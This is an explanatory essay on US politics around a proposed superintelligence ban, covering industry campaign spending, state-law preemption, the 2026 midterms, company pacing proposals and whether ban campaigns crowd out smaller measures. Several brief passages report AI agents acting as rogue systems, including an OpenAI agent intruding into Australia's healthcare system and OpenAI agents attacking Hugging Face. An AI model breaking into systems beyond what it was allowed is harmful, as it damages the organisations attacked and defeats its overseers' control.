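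Winning candidates also don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million on Republican Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost, but so did many Republicans who had no help from the AI industry.

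Individual donors gave more than the committees spent. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, but counting all of it as opposition to regulation would be misleading, because he also owns rocket and car companies and has called for more AI oversight.

The industry's mixed record in 2026 is weak evidence that it would lose a fight over a ban, because none of this tested how hard it would fight one. The two networks were arguing about how strictly to regulate AI companies, and NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI. Together they spent about $117 million, less than 0.02 percent of the four companies' planned investment for the year. If those companies thought a ban might pass, they could spend 1 percent of that investment, more than $7 billion, to stop it.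 That is nearly half of OpenSecrets' estimate of total spending on the 2024 federal elections.

### The fight over state laws

The industry has also asked Congress to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them from a budget bill. Many technology companies had wanted the moratorium. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A central dispute between the political committees is still whether one federal system should override those laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

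The outcome matters to a ban's supporters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California could restrict them before Congress acted. A federal law that overrode state rules would remove that option. But some of the industry's money is on the other side of this dispute. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad federal preemption of state laws.

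The 99–1 vote shows that technology companies can lose badly when both parties oppose them. But the industry was trying to change the law, and its opponents only had to block the change. A federal bill has to pass two chambers and avoid a veto, so blocking one is much easier than passing one. In a fight over a ban, the industry would have the advantage that the states had in 2025.

### Why an unbribed senator might vote no

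Even if AI companies spent nothing on politics, a senator could oppose a ban because of its effect on her constituents. Data centers bring construction jobs and tax revenue. Millions of people who have never chosen to invest in AI own part of it through pension funds that track a share index. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains that funds tracking MSCI's indexes had to buy Anthropic's stock when it joined them on November 30. As the laboratories list their shares, more savers will lose money if a ban passes.

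The threat of job losses can also be a reason to support the ban. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, recalls a 2025 report in which Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. The number is speculative, but a worker who expects a better model to replace him has little reason to defend the company building it.

Legislators may also vote against a ban because of rivalry with China, and that reason would remain if AI companies stopped giving money to politicians. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A legislator can sincerely hold this objection, even though it may be a convenient excuse for a company.

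These motives call for different responses. Limits on campaign spending might weaken the lobbyists, but they wouldn't protect pensions. A government could compensate investors or phase a ban in, though full compensation at current valuations would be enormously expensive. Only an agreement with Beijing, or good evidence that Chinese companies would not take the lead, would reassure people mainly worried about China.

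### The Sanders–Casar bill after the elections

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September. Democrats won both in the November midterms, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which relied on the Associated Press's race calls. National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) counted at least 54 senators on the Democratic side, including independents such as Sanders, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. It forecast that the party would hold more than 250 of the 435 House seats.

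The bill has not advanced. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Bills that have not been enacted expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January.

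On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only a president can formally declare one, and no vote followed the speech, Gioino notes. He is due to lead the Senate's health, education and labor committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, but the new bill may well go back to the commerce committee. In the House, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and original sponsor of the bill, is on the relevant committee, oversight, and sits on two of its subcommittees. The day after the elections, she called for her party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda.

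Even a united Democratic Party couldn't pass the bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate if a minority wants to block them, so with 54 seats the Democrats would need six Republicans. They could abolish that rule by a majority vote, but the president could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, so the Democrats would need 13 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

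The Democratic Party is not united either. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, has asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, which is much less than a ban.

Shortly before the elections, Trump said that if the Democrats won Congress, "I'll become Mr. Veto," although he added that he would probably make deals at some point, NPR reports. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval. Trump prefers voluntary promises, and on September 29 he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls,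 an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

The accord still marks a small change in Trump's position. Two weeks earlier he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then accepted that the companies needed some outside checks, though he let them decide whether to comply.

Unless Trump changes his mind or dozens of Republicans break with him, the bill will not become law before his term ends in January 2029. His veto would be enough to stop it even if the industry did no lobbying. The industry's money may matter more in the next presidential election, when voters will choose the person who could sign such a bill.

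### How quickly political limits can move

The advocates answer that what is politically impossible one year can become law the next. Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power is an example. In late 2010 its parliament voted to keep the country's reactors running for longer. After the Fukushima disaster the following March, the same parliament voted 513 to 79, by the end of June, to close them all by 2022. Large companies owned the reactors, which had been producing more than a fifth of the country's electricity. The companies sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

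But Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, other ways to make electricity, and a chancellor who had changed her mind. It also acted after a disaster. An AI disaster that killed a few people and frightened many more might have the same effect, but the advocates fear one that would kill everyone, after which no ban could be passed.

The ban's advocates hope that smaller incidents will be enough. In his December speech, Sanders cited a multi-day outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency, and the British prime minister's statement that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he also described an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system as the first known breach of a sovereign government by a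 rogue AI. These incidents could increase support for a ban even though some are poor arguments for one, since forbidding superintelligence wouldn't stop criminals from using existing models to attack a bank.

Public opinion is hostile to the industry. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. In a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Voters also approved 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centers.

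It is less clear that many people voted for a superintelligence ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out that opposition to data centers also reflects worries about electricity bills and noise, and NPR says that the cost of living and public corruption defined the midterm campaign. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in 2025, 64 percent of American adults said that developers should not create superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. This is more direct evidence of support for a ban, but the institute itself wants one, and the pollsters didn't ask people what they would give up to get it.

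Support among politicians has grown from a low base. In September, Axios reported that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. By December, Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, had backed similar proposals (Curi, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency*). Sanders has also appeared at a conference on AI with Republicans, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. But to pass, the bill would need votes from many Republicans in Congress.

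### Slowing down and stopping

The advocates' most surprising allies work in the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. By Curi's count, more than 1,000 scientists have signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Sanders cites these warnings in support of his bill. Because of them, a legislator can now call for limits without seeming to know less about AI than the people who build it.

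However, someone can endorse a slower pace and still oppose a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian governments must not build advanced AI first, its benefits will be great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Employees who signed a letter about pace may want more than he does, but their signatures don't show this, because an opponent of the ban could also want the international work on governance tools that the letter requested.

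Amodei proposes binding laws that would require risk assessments, tests, and outside evaluators with employee-like access, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. If a company now produces a new generation every six months and could do nothing useful during a 90-day wait, each generation would take nine months, and the company would advance about a third more slowly. The actual slowdown would be smaller because its researchers could keep working with the older model. A ban, by contrast, is meant to keep AI development from reaching superintelligence at all.

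Anthropic has started with milder rules for itself. It will wait 14 days, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when its safety work is finished. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month.

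Investors didn't treat the announcement as bad news. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day. Some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock by the end of the day. Still, it would be odd for shares to rise if investors thought the company had brought a ban closer.

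OpenAI's position sounds more like a ban, but it would let AI development continue. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman say that they would rather never build a superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They propose limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

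OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people resembles the conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, but the Statement would give scientists and the public a say, whereas OpenAI would let laboratories agree on the standards among themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some gains from step-by-step reasoning.

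### What would count as progress toward a ban

Sanders's reintroduction of the bill in January will not show that more has become politically possible, because a senator can introduce a bill without anyone else's support. More speeches, open letters, voluntary delays and votes against data centers would also be weak evidence.

A hearing on the bill in the commerce committee would mean slightly more, and a vote to send it to the full Senate much more, because members would have to take a position that opponents could use against them. The number of Republican sponsors will be the most informative figure in 2027. One or two could be mavericks, but six would be enough to overcome a blocking minority if every Democrat agreed. It would also be significant if Trump accepted compulsory licensing, though that is not a ban, because he would be reversing one of his own orders.

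If Leading the Future began running advertisements against a superintelligence ban in competitive races, that would show that its donors thought a ban could pass. A sharp fall in AI shares after a committee vote would show the same about investors. The opposite kind of evidence would be a leading company's support for a law that indefinitely forbade its own next model, which no leading company has given.

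The 2028 presidential primaries will test whether a ban can win support beyond the left of the Democratic Party. If a candidate who promised to sign one won the nomination, Trump's power to veto it would matter much less. Congress could also pass the bill before then. If Trump vetoed it, the companies could carry on as before, but critics could no longer claim that the industry's money prevents a legislature from voting for a ban.

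## Does campaigning for a ban crowd out smaller measures?

The Sanders–Casar bill will probably not become law before 2029, so its supporters may spend years campaigning for it without success. Some people who want governments to regulate AI fear that the campaign will make smaller laws harder to pass in the meantime. They argue that it uses up attention and money that reformers need, makes anyone who asks for AI rules look like an extremist, or distracts people from the harm that AI already does.

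### Attention and money

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, agrees that Congress should set up a federal framework for AI. He wants the framework to apply existing laws against fraud and hacking, and add narrow rules where those laws fall short. He thinks that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, legislators should have been discussing how to give businesses better defenses, but that talk of total shutdowns will "cloud out the discourse".

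O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a similar argument in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment two years before the Statement on Superintelligence. He wrote that policymakers could in theory deal with both superintelligence and more familiar problems, but that "limited attention, resources, and political capital often force prioritization."

Congress is short of time. In September 2026 the House had one week to act on AI before it broke for the elections, WLRN reported. But the ban has taken up hardly any of that time, because the bill has not left committee. It could compete more with other bills in 2027. Sanders and Casar called their bill a starting point for AI regulation and said it should be a top priority for a Democratic Congress, according to Common Dreams. A committee that spent a month on superintelligence would have less time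 for a bill on safety audits.

Other disputes could delay the smaller bills just as much. Democrats disagree over whether the House should create a special panel on AI, which some incoming committee leaders reportedly oppose to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The evidence that a ban campaign diverts money from smaller measures is also weak. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that worries about advanced AI attract donations, but the money funded research, not a campaign for a ban. Some donors would never choose between the two causes. Amodei, who backed the Public First network in the midterms, opposes a ban and presumably would not have given the money to ban campaigners.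 The two causes compete more directly for the few foundations and policy specialists who could work on either.

Campaigners can also increase the total attention AI gets. Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's program of briefing legislators directly, says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, while policy organizations worried about seeming respectable. A legislator who learns about AI risk from a ban campaigner may end up voting for audits. But Alfour wrote in February, and by September the president was publicly calling the danger a hoax, so fewer legislators can still be hearing about it for the first time.

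### Concern about present harms

O'Shaughnessy feared that a focus on superintelligence would also let companies avoid questions about their existing products. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with leading developers, but they covered only models more powerful than any then available. Sam Altman told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today", and avoided difficult questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also worried that officials would treat AI as a security issue and make decisions in bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups are not represented.

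Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

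This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. But the survey experiments measured what people felt soon after reading headlines, and a government department's budget is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in a review of the research. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible, which the experiments can't rule out.

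It is also hard to show that warnings about superintelligence caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise, including the premise that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment and the investment then made people worry more about extinction. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. Altman's testimony fits that description, but executives who don't want to discuss copyright can usually avoid it without talking about extinction.

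### Does an extreme demand help or hurt the moderates?

In September 2025 some advocates of AI safety were trying to turn their cause into a popular movement. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned that they were about to "change the AI policy debate for the worse" and were starting something they couldn't control. If he is right, a policy specialist who asks for safety audits may have to answer for what the angriest protesters say. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues instead that the field may not get what it wants without broader support.

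Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It might discredit the moderates by association, or make them look reasonable by comparison. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested these effects in two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656.

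Each participant read about two activist groups. The researchers varied the first group's goal and its methods separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels from cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at cars. The second group was always moderate, and everyone read the same description of it. The table shows average support for the second group.

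| First group's goal | First group's methods | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Peaceful | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical | Peaceful | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate | Destructive or threatening | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Destructive or threatening | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group used radical methods, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in one experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the other. Both increases were small, about 14 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied). The first group's goal had no statistically significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

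The campaign for a superintelligence ban is peaceful, so this study gives no good evidence that asking for a ban will make audits more popular. But it doesn't support Leicht's fear either, because the radical goal didn't make people reject the moderate group. The group that held the radical goal lost support. In the animal rights experiment, its support was 4.46 with a moderate goal and 2.53 with a radical one.

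Simpson and colleagues expect that a radical flank could hurt the moderates if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were the same or closely allied, but they did not test this. Their participants also read about the groups one right after the other, which makes a contrast easier to notice, and were members of the public rather than legislators.

Some opponents of AI regulation do treat moderates and advocates of a ban as one group. In September, when company leaders asked only for slower development, Trump rejected their request and in the same post dismissed the claim that AI would destroy the world. Moderates such as Amodei and the Alliance for Secure AI have distanced themselves from a ban. Simpson and colleagues think such distancing should make moderates look more reasonable.

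The advocates' demand may also be less radical than it looks in Washington. Zvi stresses in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the Statement is narrow, since it doesn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, most Americans agreed with something close to it. If voters already find a ban reasonable, calling for one can neither discredit people who propose smaller measures nor make them look moderate by comparison.

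### What has happened since October 2025

Several more modest measures have advanced while the campaign for a ban was growing.

| Measure | What it requires | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | The governor signed it in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | The legislature passed it in June 2025 and the governor signed it in December |
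| Utah's HB 286 | Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | It died in the state senate in 2026 |
| Frontier Act (federal) | Audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk | Sponsors introduced it in July 2026 and are revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Developers must be able to shut advanced systems down | Sponsors introduced it in July 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (federal) | A federal agency must develop ways to find and control AI agents | Sponsors announced it in September 2026 |

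This record shows that states can pass moderate laws while people are demanding a ban, but it doesn't show that the demand helped. The Future of Life Institute published the Statement about three weeks after California's governor signed SB 53 and four months after New York's legislature passed its bill. Illinois legislators had been considering safety protocols and audits for large developers since February 2025.

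The same events could also have strengthened both the campaign for a ban and the campaign for smaller measures. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the attack on Hugging Face, which also alarmed people who want a ban. The Los Angeles Times reports that several possible presidential candidates hurried to publish their own AI plans in the weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. The demand for a ban may have made it safer for them to propose something milder, but they could have been reacting to the same news.

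When a moderate bill fails, the ban campaign is not necessarily to blame. Utah's bill came from a Republican, Doug Fiefia, and a House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then told the state senate's majority leader in a letter it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The administration had already been trying to stop states from regulating AI, and nothing in the reported letter concerned superintelligence.

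A better test would be whether legislators briefed by ban campaigners are more or less likely to support audits or incident reporting than similar legislators who weren't briefed. If ControlAI chose at random whom to brief first, researchers could measure the effect fairly well.

Until someone does this, people have to decide how much of a reduction in smaller measures' chances of passing they would accept from a campaign for a ban. Suppose a ban would reduce the risk of catastrophe ten times as much as a moderate law would. A campaign that lowered the moderate law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points would still be worthwhile if it raised the ban's chance by more than one point. Someone who thought audits would remove most of the danger would need a much larger increase in the ban's chance. For people who mainly care about fraud or discrimination, even a successful ban might not make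 up for losing a law against those.

### The first steps toward a ban

The advocates reply that they and the moderates could want much the same things for several years. Scher and colleagues illustrate this with a six-stage path from the present to their proposed agreement. They call the path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

The plan begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. The two governments would also start tracking chips, share information about AI developments and pay for early research on verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels, tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems and give notice of very large training runs. They would not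 negotiate limits on training until the third stage, when they would also test ways to check how chips are used. The agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. In the last two stages, people would solve the safety problems and then carefully build superintelligence.

Someone who opposes a ban could support nearly everything in the first two stages. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September resembles one of the steps. Scher and colleagues also list things a government could do alone, such as requiring AI companies to share important developments with officials, funding better tests and planning responses to incidents. The Frontier Act would go further in one respect by letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN.

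*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this sort of preparation "building the brakes". It argues that governments should give themselves the option to restrain AI in case they get stronger evidence that they have to. A legislator could agree with that without having decided whether to restrain AI.

But the two paths share less in practice than they do in MIRI's plan. The state laws and the Frontier Act focus on how developers manage risk, and a company could comply with all of them without disclosing where its chips are. Chip tracking has more support among people who want to keep the technology from China. In November, members of both parties pushed for stricter export controls in the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Better tracking would help future inspectors, but it could also make the later stages harder to negotiate, because China already sees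 American chip controls as an attempt to hold it back.

### When a weak law blocks a stronger one

A modest law can stop legislators from passing a stricter one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June plan by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The plan would also have overridden state laws that did more, for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

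The Frontier Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced the next month, had a similar problem. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors wanted uniform national standards, so the bill barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. But on November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hasn't released the full text.

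A weak law can also remove the pressure for a strong one by dealing with what upset the public. The 1963 nuclear test treaty, which left underground explosions legal, greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and public protest faded. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and countries did not sign a treaty against all tests until 1996.

Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments agreed in 1987 to halve production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals and in 1990 to phase it out. Between the two agreements, scientists kept reporting damage to the ozone layer, and the treaty required regular reviews of their evidence.

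Laws that make AI companies report incidents look more like the Montreal Protocol, because each report could give legislators a new reason to act. A law that only reduced AI fraud or job losses might be more like the 1963 treaty. It would help people, but it could make them less angry at the AI industry while companies kept working toward superintelligence.

### Disagreement over data centers

The advocates disagree about which partial measures to support. Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, whereas Leahy and Alfour reject an American ban on building them. They expect companies would respond by turning to better algorithms or moving abroad. They also call such a ban "unilateral disarmament", because armies, scientists and businesses all use AI, and China would have no reason to follow the American example. They don't apply this last objection to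 outlawing superintelligence itself, which they think no country could control or use.

A moratorium might still be politically useful, because it attracts voters who have never thought about superintelligence. William Lawrence, a Democrat just elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign around opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Sterri and Skjelbred similarly suggest that the best way to secure human survival may be through worker movements, which have their own reasons to oppose AI.

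Such a coalition could be hard to hold together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting a data center and researchers worried about superintelligence. Congress may also satisfy some of these groups separately. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centers. If that protection works, voters who opposed a data center because of electricity costs will have what they wanted, and the campaign against superintelligence may lose their support.
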